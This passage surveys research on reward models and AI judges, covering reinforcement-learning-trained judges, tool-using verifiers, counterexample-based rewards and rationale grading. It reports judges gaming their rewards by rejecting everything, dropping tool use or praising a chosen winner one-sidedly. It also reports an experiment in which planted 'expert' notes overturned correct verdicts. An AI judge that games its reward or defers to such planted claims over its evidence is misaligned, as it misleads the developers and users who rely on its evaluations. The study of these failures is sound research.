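*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips the imitation stage. According to Liang and colleagues, the model learns to reason before judging without any sample rationales, and it spends more computation on harder cases. To see what reinforcement learning had changed, its developers counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The 32-billion-parameter version used such reasoning patterns more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size. The counts show that the rationales read differently, but not whether these patterns changed any verdicts.

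The fourth model is J1, from Meta. Five of its seven authors had worked on *Self-Taught Evaluators*. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned requests with and without checkable answers into comparisons with a known winner, so that a rule could reward the verdict in both cases. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that J1 combines GRPO with positional consistency, meaning that the verdict should stay the same when the two responses are swapped. The trained judges learned to write out criteria, produce their own reference answers and recheck the responses. They learned to produce reference answers, which had been the best remedy for GPT-4's mistakes in mathematics, from training on verdicts alone.

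The 8-billion-parameter J1 scores 85.7 per cent on RewardBench in the list by Liang and colleagues. It scores 42.0 per cent on JudgeBench when a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders of the two responses. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. A Qwen3 model with half as many parameters and no further training scores 50.0 per cent on JudgeBench but only 78.6 per cent on RewardBench. The choice of starting model can therefore matter as much as the training.

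### Breadth, depth and a second look

Rationales grew longer under reinforcement learning, and since late 2025 researchers have studied what the extra text should contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish breadth (judging a response on many principles) from depth (checking a few thoroughly). They made rationales of both kinds from the same raw material. For breadth, a language model merged the principles from several independent rationales. For depth, it first solved the problem, then used its solution to judge the responses on at most about three principles.

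They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 9,000 such rationales, then applied GRPO using 21,000 comparisons labeled only with verdicts. The mixed version, Mix-GRM, learned to use broad reasoning for matters of preference and deep reasoning for questions with correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after GRPO.

| Rationales in training | Preference, before | Preference, after | Correctness, before | Correctness, after |
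|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

Breadth clearly hurts on tasks with a correct answer. After GRPO, the breadth-only judge was almost five points behind the one trained on unstructured rationales. The evidence that breadth helps on matters of preference is weaker, because the depth-only judge had caught up by the end of training.

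GRPO also made Mix-GRM more consistent in using breadth to judge preference and depth to judge correctness, although the reward depended only on the verdict. This is an example of the indirect pressure towards better reasoning, and it appeared where one form of reasoning led to right verdicts more often. Verdict scores don't measure whether the individual statements in the rationales became more accurate.

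Mix-GRM averaged 79.4 per cent over five benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-8B, which outputs only a score, averaged 76.5 but scored higher than Mix-GRM on RewardBench and its successor. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, averaged 87.2.

Jiao and colleagues think the problem with long rationales is a lack of focus. They examined how a recent reasoning reward model used its tokens and found that it touched on many criteria without examining the important ones closely. Their model, branch-and-rethink, works in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. They report that it had the highest average score across three benchmarks among the reward models they compared.

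Both turns get the same reward, which is 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for text in the wrong format. So a first turn that flags a nonexistent problem isn't penalized if the verdict is right. The large format penalty can also give wrong verdicts a small positive advantage. In a group of eight with five right verdicts, two wrong ones and one malformed rationale, the mean reward is −15, so the wrong verdicts are above average and each gets an advantage of about +0.15. This effect should fade once the model has learned the format.

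### Agreement in place of labels

The methods so far need a known winner for each pair. *ConsistRM* takes its labels from the judge's own verdicts. Count a vote for response A as −1 and a vote for response B as +1. The label for a pair is then

label = sign of (average of the current verdicts + average of the earlier labels)

Suppose A counts as −1 and B as +1. If five of eight current rationales favour A and three favour B, their average is −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels were B and one was A, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label is B, and the five rationales that chose A lose a point each. Including the earlier labels keeps the judge's latest rationales from determining the label alone. If the two averages sum to zero, the pair has no effect on training.

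Liang and colleagues also reward the rationale directly. A separate model measures how similar the eight critiques are in meaning, and the ones most similar to the rest get an extra reward of 0.1 if their verdict matches the label.

Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9 per cent without further training, 72.5 after GRPO on labelled data and 73.5 with ConsistRM. The bonus for similar critiques added 1.3 points to ConsistRM's average. Verdicts also depended less on the order of the responses.

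But similarity measures how typical a critique is, not whether it is correct. If seven critiques praise the layout and one points out that the response wrongly gives 12 × 3 as 38, the bonus goes to the praise. A mistake the judge makes consistently also produces a consistent label, which training will reinforce. The better scores suggest that such cases were in the minority on these benchmarks. They would be more common if the judge were scoring a policy that had learned to exploit its weaknesses.

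### What the training needs

Full reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and combines several components. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) removed them one at a time. Their verifiers read two to five programs for a competition problem and try to pick the one that passes every test, without running any of them. Guessing would be right 32.1 per cent of the time. The full method, GRPO with up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, was right 44.4 per cent of the time with 1.5 billion parameters and 80.5 per cent with 14 billion, averaged over four test sets. The table gives the percentage points lost without each component.

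| Component removed | 1.5 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 9.0 | 26.3 |
| Learning from wrong verdicts | 12.1 | about 12.6 |
| New rationales during training | 23.3 | 6.7 |

The version without long reasoning started from a different model and had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, so its scores also reflect those differences. With the same token limit, long-form reasoning added only 2.4 points for the small verifier and 8.4 for the large one. Most of the large verifier's benefit came from the higher token limit.

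The loss from dropping wrong verdicts is consistent with the contrast between STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the version without new rationales using DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The small verifier fell below chance, mainly because it gave a readable verdict only 43 per cent of the time. The large verifier came within seven points of GRPO and cost $7 per training step, compared with $37 for GRPO.

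On near-miss programs, which pass 70 to 90 per cent of the tests, however, the training method hardly mattered. The large verifier scored 66.8 per cent with the full method, 67.6 with DPO and 65.2 without wrong verdicts. With short reasoning it scored 44.2, so finding one small bug in an otherwise good program seems to depend on working through the code.

Long reasoning also made the verifiers harder to fool. Venkatkrishna and colleagues edited the programs in one test set so that wrong ones looked better and right ones looked worse. The small verifier, limited to about 4,000 tokens, scored 31.2 per cent, slightly below chance. The large one with the full budget scored 83.7 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent on unedited programs. Size and budget both contributed to the improvement. But at 7 billion parameters, switching to long-form reasoning without a larger budget made the verifier easier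 to fool.

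## Checking claims with external tools, 2023 to 2026

The verifiers in *Aletheia* chose between programs by reading them, without running any. A reward model with access to an interpreter and a search engine can run a program to see what it does, use Python for a calculation, or look up a date. A rationale that reports such results is more likely to be grounded than one that relies on the model's memory and mental arithmetic.

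Li, Chai and colleagues proposed tool-augmented reward modelling in 2023. A tool-augmented reward model writes a thought about what to check, calls a tool and reads the output, known as the observation, repeating these steps until it is ready to give a score. According to *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), earlier tool-using evaluators typically had general tools such as calculators and search engines, and developers often prompted a model to use them instead of training it to. By late 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to teach reward models when to call a tool.

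### From a claim to a verdict

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest designs. It trains a policy on questions without supplied answers. An older method, TTRL, trains a policy on its own majority votes, so if the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common. Liao and colleagues therefore give extra votes to solutions that pass a check.

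In the pens example, where 12 pens cost £3 each and orders over £30 get £5 off, Answer B gives 12 × 3 as 38 and ends with £33. The check could go like this:

1. A language model, the verifier, extracts the final answer, 33.
2. The verifier turns the solution's reasoning into a short Python program, which multiplies 12 by 3 and subtracts 5 if the total is over 30.
3. The interpreter runs the program and returns 31.
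4. The verifier compares 31 with 33. They differ, so the solution fails.
5. The solution keeps its single vote, whereas a solution that passes gets several, five in the most successful setting.

If three solutions end with £33, two end with £31, and only those two pass the check, £31 wins by ten votes to three. Each solution that ends with £31 earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing.

Only the third step is fully reliable. The verifier must first choose what to check and then express the claim as a program, and both steps can go wrong. In a long solution, it may check ten correct sums and skip the one doubtful assumption. The program can also repeat the solution's mistake. Suppose a solution leaves out a £5 discount and reads "12 × 3 = 36, so £36". A program that copies this reasoning prints 36 and confirms the wrong answer. Writing the program from the question instead would expose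 the missing discount, but then the verifier is solving the problem itself and can make its own mistakes. The correct sums with the wrong quantity that Puduppully and colleagues found would also pass a check that only repeats the arithmetic.

After the program runs, the verifier still has to interpret the result. An error message may mean that the solution is wrong or that the verifier wrote bad code. A clear result also has no effect if the verifier ignores it when giving its verdict.

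A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters judged only 73.2 per cent of the solutions correctly. On a hard test, where most solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejected everything could be more accurate. This is a good reason to give verified solutions extra votes, as Liao and colleagues do, instead of discarding the rest. They found discarding less reliable. With an even smaller verifier that could barely write code, the chosen answers became less stable than under plain voting.

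Even so, the method improved training. On the AIME 2024 exam, a small mathematics model scored 15.8 per cent after training with plain votes, 18.3 per cent when the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier judged solutions without running code, and 20.8 per cent when the verifier could run code. So roughly half of the improvement came from having a second model read the solutions. This split is approximate because the first and last scores varied by about two points between runs.

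The gain was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different". The verifier writes each statement as a logical constraint, and the program Z3 checks them. The only consistent solution is that A is a knave and B is a knight. The policy solved 52.1 per cent of these puzzles before training, 48.6 per cent after training with plain votes, and 78.5 per cent after training with the tool. Translating statements into constraints is probably easier here, because the whole puzzle fits into two short formulas.

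### Training a judge to use tools

Checking an answer against a known correct one seems easy, but in science the same quantity can appear as different formulas or in different units. A simple rule-based checker can fail to match "2*2" with "4", and language models make mistakes in long calculations. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model first imitated about 29,000 short examples of tool use. At that point, 76 per cent of its verdicts were right when it used a tool. It then trained by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

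| Verdict | With a tool | Without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

Accuracy with tools rose to 90 per cent. Using a tool adds half a point to the reward, whether the verdict is right or wrong. This bonus doesn't depend on what the tool did, so a model could earn it by using Python to compute 1 + 1. The higher accuracy suggests that many of the calls were useful, but it doesn't show how often a tool's output changed the verdict.

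The trained model scored 91.9 per cent on the hard part of VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, compared with 88.7 for OpenAI's o3 and 84.1 for the starting model. It used an average of 95 tokens per verdict, compared with 870 for the starting model. A call to Python can replace a long written calculation, although the token count does not include the time the tool takes. The outputs are also shorter partly because Feng and colleagues removed training examples longer than 200 tokens. They report that policies trained on this model's verdicts did better on AIME 2024 and 2025 than policies trained with other kinds of verifier.

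Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a reward model that, unlike CoSineVerifier, judges solutions without a reference answer. It checks each solution twice. The forward pass starts from the facts in the problem and checks whether each step justifies the next, through to the conclusion. The backward pass starts from the answer and checks whether it meets every condition in the problem. For the solution that forgot the discount, a forward pass might approve 12 × 3 = 36, while a backward pass would check whether an order of £36 qualifies for £5 off.

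In each pass, the model plans its checks, carries them out with Python where that helps, and ends with "True" or "False". The score depends on the probability of "True", as in *Generative Verifiers*. During reinforcement learning, the model gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It gets no separate reward for using tools or checking accurately.

In several tests, the 4-billion-parameter version picked the solution it judged best from 128 candidates for each problem. On MATH500, 79.0 per cent of its choices were correct, 6.6 points more than the strongest alternative, Qwen3-4B, the model it was built on, which scored 72.4 per cent. The 25.2-point gain that the paper highlights is over an outcome reward model that scored 53.8 per cent. On AIME 2024, the new model chose correct solutions to 16 of 30 problems, and the best process reward model did so for 14. On GSM8K, the same process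 reward model did better, scoring 95.4 per cent to the new model's 93.3.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues also found that their model was much better than Qwen3-4B even without tools, and that tools improved it further. Tools may not be the main factor, because a full verification included only 1.6 tool calls on average. It used 8,349 tokens and took 323 seconds, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for Qwen3-4B, and most of the extra work was writing and checking in words.

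### How much the tools add

Measuring what the tools contribute requires comparing the same judge with and without them. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using an add-on for existing judges that compare two responses. A language model first decides which tools suit the responses: web search for factual claims, code execution for programs, or Python for calculations. A language model then reads the tools' results and picks the better response. If no tool seems useful, the original judge decides alone.

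For the test of factual claims, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each question, and the researchers added errors to one of them. Told simply to pick the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, and the add-on raised this to 81 per cent. A detailed prompt that also told GPT-4o to write its own answer first reached 78 per cent without tools, so the better prompt alone gave most of the improvement that the searches had given. With that prompt, the add-on raised accuracy only to 80 per cent. Excluding ties, human annotators chose correctly 76.8 per cent of the time. In the programming and mathematics tests, tools helped in many cases but not all.

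The table lists these results with the comparison by Liao and colleagues and one by Zhao and colleagues, who had a model judge solution steps that used scientific tools. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing factual answers, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Comparing factual answers, detailed prompt | 78 | 80 |
| AIME score of the trained policy, 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | 18.3 | 20.8 |
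| AIME score of the trained policy, 7-billion-parameter verifier | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Judging steps that use scientific tools | 51 | 86 |

The measures differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. The largest gain is in the last row, where some checks compare a protein sequence with a database, and a language model can't work out the result by reasoning longer. In the other rows, a better prompt or a larger verifier does some of what the tool does.

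Tools help little with taste or tone. A search can confirm the dates in a wedding speech, but no program can test whether the speech is moving, so the add-on returns such cases to the original judge. Findeis and colleagues also warn that annotators who check only whether a response is factually correct or works may miss how readable it is.

### Documents as evidence

A retrieved document is weaker evidence than a calculation's output, because documents can be wrong. Findeis and colleagues' fact-checking tool splits a response into individual claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. A language model then decides whether the results support the claim, but the tool doesn't separately check whether the pages are reliable.

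*From Faithfulness to Correctness* separates agreement with sources from correctness. Its reward model reads a question, a set of retrieved documents and an answer. For each sentence of the answer, it first decides whether the sentence agrees with the documents, then reasons about what this implies and decides whether the sentence is correct.

Suppose the retrieved document is last year's price list, which gives the price of a pen as £2.50, and the price is now £3. A reward model that only checks agreement with the document would reward the false sentence "A pen costs £2.50" and penalise the true sentence "A pen costs £3", teaching the policy to repeat its sources' mistakes.

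The paper's example is less clear. A document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, and the answer gives 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote it. The paper gives 1948 as the year of writing and attributes the error to too much trust in a correct but misleading source. But the document doesn't mention when Orwell wrote the book, so a strict check for agreement with the document should have caught the mistake.

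To train the model, annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences in answers to queries from a Chinese search engine. One annotator judged whether each sentence agreed with the documents. A second, who could consult the web and other references, judged whether it was correct and wrote a short reason. About 87 per cent of the sentences were correct, so the main difficulty was finding the incorrect ones.

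The paper measures this with the F1 score, which is high only if the model flags most of the incorrect sentences and most of the sentences it flags are incorrect. A model trained only to judge the correctness of each sentence scored 0.319. Judging agreement first raised this to 0.324, and adding the written reasoning raised it to 0.338. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then made the model worse. Because so many sentences are correct, a model can earn a high reward by approving nearly all of them. Adding a reward for agreement and a bonus for catching incorrect sentences brought the score to 0.345. The order of these results supports the method, but the gains are small and every version still made many errors.

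Policies trained with this reward model improved more on easier questions than on difficult ones. On 94 difficult questions, the number of answers with no incorrect sentences rose from 48 to 50, and to 59 when training also used a second reward model that judged usefulness. On 100 easier questions, the number rose from 66 to 84, and to 86 with the second model. GPT-4.1 graded all these answers.

The design is also limited because the reward model receives no outside evidence except the documents. When they are wrong, it can correct them only from what it learned in training, whereas the annotators who supplied its labels could look things up.

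### Judging tool use without running the tool

Some tools are too slow to use on every step. Zhao and colleagues say that programs for comparing proteins or processing molecules often take one to five minutes per run. Their reward model, Sci-PRM, grades the steps of scientific solutions in which the policy used tools, but it doesn't run any tools itself. It reads the policy's request to the tool and the tool's output, then estimates whether the step is good.

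Zhao and colleagues did run the tools when they built the training data. A step got a negative label if its code crashed or ran for more than five minutes, or if its search found nothing. They labelled the remaining steps using sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. They also used a language model to judge whether each step used a suitable tool, gave it the right inputs and interpreted the output correctly.

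On steps with tool calls in questions about molecules and proteins, they compared accuracy and average time:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Seconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51% | 0.72 |
| Base model that runs the tools | 86% | 283 |
| Sci-PRM | 76% | 0.76 |

The paper's text gives 81 per cent for the second judge, but its table gives 86. By either figure, Sci-PRM recovers most of the benefit in less than a three-hundredth of the time. In a training run with 1,000 questions, eight solutions per question and five steps per solution, the reward model has to judge 40,000 steps. At 283 seconds per step, this would take about 3,100 hours of processing, compared with about eight hours for Sci-PRM.

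The reward also helped in training. On Mol-Instructions, a test about molecules and proteins, a policy trained with Sci-PRM scored 54.6 per cent, while one trained with a reward for the final answer scored 40.2. The advantage was 3.7 points on a chemistry test and less than one point on a test about laboratory procedures.

But a model that predicts whether a tool call was sound can make errors that running the tool would reveal. On the paper's main test, Sci-PRM had an F1 score of 0.83 on steps without tools and only 0.56 on steps with them, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test with real and invented scientific papers, it caught 88 per cent of the invented ones but accepted only 54 per cent of the real ones. A database search would settle many of these cases and takes far less time than comparing proteins, so there is less reason to replace it with a model's prediction.

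### A reason that can be tested

In most of these systems, tools check claims about the policy's work, but nothing checks the reason the judge gives for its verdict. A stricter test is possible for code, because a judge that calls a program faulty can be required to supply an input on which the program fails.

Suppose a program calculates the price of an order of £3 pens. It should take £5 off totals over £30, but it also takes £5 off a total of exactly £30. It correctly charges £31 for 12 pens, but it charges £25 instead of £30 for 10 pens. The order of 10 pens is a counterexample that anyone who knows the correct price can confirm without trusting the judge.

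Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge called Arbiter to assess programs written for competition problems. It reads the problem and one program, and it can write and run its own tests. It then gives a verdict and, if it rejects the program, a written diagnosis and a short script that generates an input meant to make the program fail. An external system checks that the input follows the problem's rules and that the rejected program fails on it.

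The first attempt rewarded only the verdict. Since 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, the judge could easily earn reward by rejecting everything. The average reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. The judge also nearly stopped testing, going from 4.9 tool calls per program to less than one, because it could earn the reward without using the tools.

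The final reward for rejecting a faulty program depends mainly on the counterexample:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The judge rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The input generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input follows the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| The judge names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The judge earns 1 for correctly accepting a program and needs no further evidence, because a failed search for a fault doesn't prove that a program is correct. This can reward the judge for accepting a program that it rates as probably faulty. Suppose it assigns a program a 30 per cent chance of being correct but can't find a failing input. Accepting the program earns 0.30 on average. Rejecting it with a valid input that causes no failure earns 0.20 if the program is faulty, or about 0.14 on average.

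Deng and colleagues tested a penalty for when the judge accepted faulty programs. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent. But the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7 to 62.9 per cent, so they left the penalty out.

The model that became Arbiter found valid counterexamples for 16.1 per cent of faulty programs without tools, 40.6 per cent with tools, and 62.7 per cent after training. On a new test set with both correct and faulty programs, training raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 71.4 to 87.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger general model, found counterexamples for 75.7 per cent of faulty programs without tools, so greater ability can partly compensate for not running code.

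Before training, the model did worse with tools on one test, a set of hard programs that were all faulty. It rejected 87.6 per cent of them without tools but only 67.4 per cent with tools. It may have treated its failure to find a fault as a sign that the program was correct. It may also have been rejecting most programs by default when it had no tools, since its accuracy without them on the mixed test set was close to what it would get by rejecting every program.

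A working counterexample proves that the program is faulty, but not that the diagnosis is right. In the pens example, a judge could submit an order of 10 pens and wrongly claim that the program fails on very large orders. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Counterexamples worked for 71.6 per cent of the diagnoses they judged correct and 10.3 per cent of those they judged incorrect or empty. The test is therefore informative, but it rejects some correct diagnoses and passes some bad ones.

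Arbiter's diagnoses were useful even though its training did not reward correct ones. Deng and colleagues gave Arbiter's feedback to GPT-OSS-120B so that it could repair its programs. On the hardest problems, with up to eight submissions, it averaged 39.1 points with the verdict and diagnosis, and 35.8 with the verdict and counterexample generator. Adding the generator to the diagnosis did not consistently improve the score. A failing input shows that a program has a fault, and a good diagnosis also shows where to look for it.

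Besides an interpreter, this method needs a reference solution to tell whether the output is wrong and a separate program to tell whether the input is allowed. Programming contests often have both, but new software usually has no reference solution.

### Evidence gathered and then ignored

Even a judge that finds decisive evidence may not follow it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that evaluate other AI systems on tasks such as repairing software, moving files and searching the web. The judges could inspect the finished work, run code and query databases. Each judge evaluated every case three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

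The note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. It affected all four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) on all five sets of tasks. In one case, the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed this again but deferred to the expert, lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work.

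Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each changed verdict with the judge's original evaluation and classify what had gone wrong. For the two Claude judges, they classified 67 to 75 per cent of the harmful changes as "over-trust". In these cases the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion in writing, but then gave the verdict in the note. The rationale can therefore be well grounded even though the judge doesn't base its verdict on the facts in it. The other two judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence that supported the note. One of the three classifying models, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges, so it classified some of its own mistakes.

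A note claiming that a fault was present had much more effect on the judges' verdicts than a note asking them to check for one. Notes also had more effect when they were attributed to an expert rather than another language model, and when they used "definitely" rather than "might". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work changed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were more easily led to reject good work than to accept bad work.

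The Claude judges were more likely to give in when they had taken more steps to investigate, while the other two judges were less likely to. The correlations are weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in size, and may reflect the difficulty of the cases, since a hard case takes longer to investigate and leaves more room for doubt. So these results don't show that investigating makes a judge more suggestible.

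The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so following it helped whenever the judge had been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30 per cent of its wrong verdicts after reading the note, but across all the judges, only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts that changed to wrong because of the note, and the percentage of wrong verdicts that it corrected.

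| Remedy | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| A warning not to rely on earlier verdicts | 5 | 12 |
| Instructions drawn from the judge's past evaluations | 8 | 13 |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16 | 19 |
| A second check of negative verdicts | 16 | 29 |

Suppose the judge is right in 80 of 100 cases without the note. With the note but no remedy, the judge changes about 14 right verdicts to wrong and 6 wrong ones to right, a net loss of about 8. With the warning, those numbers fall to 4 and about 2, a net loss of about 2. The warning helps in this example, but Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Requiring the judge to cite evidence did much less to protect right verdicts, probably because the judge usually had the evidence already.

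## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict, from late 2025

Arbiter could back up a rejection with an input on which the program failed. Most reasons can't be checked by running a program, such as the claim that a written proof has a gap or that a reply to an upset friend sounds cold. From late 2025, several groups instead had a second language model grade the rationale, and made the reward model's reward depend on both that grade and the verdict.

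### Checking the faults a verifier names

Shao and colleagues, at DeepSeek, did this for mathematical proofs in November 2025. Their fault-listing verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Experts scored the training proofs on the same scale. Provided the output had the right format, the first version of the reward was

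score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward did not stop the verifier from inventing faults, so Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a sample of analyses, and the meta-verifier learned by reinforcement learning to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if none of the faults it names is real and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if they are all real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the faults. The new reward is

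format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5, and the verifier also gives it 0.5 but lists one real fault and one invented one. The verifier's reward falls from 1 to 0.5. If both faults are invented, the reward is 0.

With the new reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these grades and was also used to reward the verifier in training, so the grades may overstate the gain. Grades from experts would be better evidence.

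The meta-verifier also checks only the faults that an analysis names. It is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no fault, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The score reward partly closes this gap, because a verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns nothing. But if a proof has two fatal errors, naming one is enough for the full reward. Meta-verification is therefore better at ensuring that the named faults are grounded in the proof than at ensuring that the list is complete.

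Checking a named fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis reported a genuine fault, it got 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

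The same check helps train the model that writes the proofs, which must also assess its own work. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 for describing the flaws accurately and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result also depended on a very large search, so it doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed.

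### Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones

A fault in a proof either exists or it doesn't, but when a judge compares two chat responses, all its remarks may be true and still miss the considerations that matter. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team tested for this with Rationale Consistency, which measures how well a judge's reasons agree with those of experts.

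The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. Wang and colleagues took 250 cases from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split the explanations into specific points and dropped vague or contradictory remarks. Each case has three to seven points, averaging 4.4.

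The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the two lists. It gives each human reason a score from 0, if the judge missed it, contradicted it or mentioned it only vaguely, to 1, if the judge stated it fully. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. The measure is

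Rationale Consistency = average over cases of (total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human reasons)

In one of the paper's cases, a user asks for advertisements for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters, that include the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred Response B and gave four reasons: Response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B. But o3-mini cited B's emojis, labels and heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths without checking the length of either response, and it matched none of the experts' reasons. The larger model, o3, matched three, for a score of 0.75.

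Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well behind on reasons. The best models scored only around 0.4 on Rationale Consistency.

The ranking of the models seems reliable. Two very different graders, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost identical scores, and the order stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because whether 0.4 is good or poor depends on how many of one expert's reasons another expert would usually recover.

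Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. These experiments don't examine hidden goals. The evidence against o3-mini is that it relied on emojis and labels in its explanation, which is poor judging rather than deception.

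### Average precision as a reward

Wang and colleagues trained judges on this comparison using average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. For each of the judge's reasons that matched a human one, they calculated what share of the reasons up to and including it were matches. They then added these shares and divided by the number of human reasons.

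Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Matches in the first two positions would give 0.50, and matches in the fourth and fifth only 0.16. The full reward is

reward = average precision × outcome

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge in the example earns 0.42 if it picks the right response and nothing otherwise.

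Average precision can still rank the rationales when all of them reach the right verdict, a case in which outcome-only GRPO provides no training signal. However, reasons listed after the last match do not lower the score. The judge could add five invented faults to the end of its list and still score 0.42, and Wang and colleagues did not limit the length of the list during training.

They compared this reward with an outcome-only reward, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the effect on the reasons. One-sided praise means praising one response without comparing it with the other.

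| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only | Reasons and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| One-sided praise | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse, even though the verdicts earned almost the same reward in both runs. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that finding an error takes more effort than writing "Response B is more detailed", which earns the same reward when B is the right choice. They take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, but counting phrases can't show when the judge made its choice.

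The fall to 0.05 per cent partly reflects the reference lists. GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems, so a judge trained to match these lists had to write about faults. The results were also less impressive for creative writing than for HelpSteer3, because the new reward prevented the decay in creative writing but barely improved on the model before training.

The verdicts also became more accurate. On JudgeBench, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1 per cent when trained with the new reward and 70.0 per cent when trained on outcomes alone. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0 and 75.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues then used the larger judges to train policies. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of responses to user requests, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1 per cent and the one trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0. On difficult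 requests, they scored 21.2 and 19.1 per cent, with overlapping margins of error.

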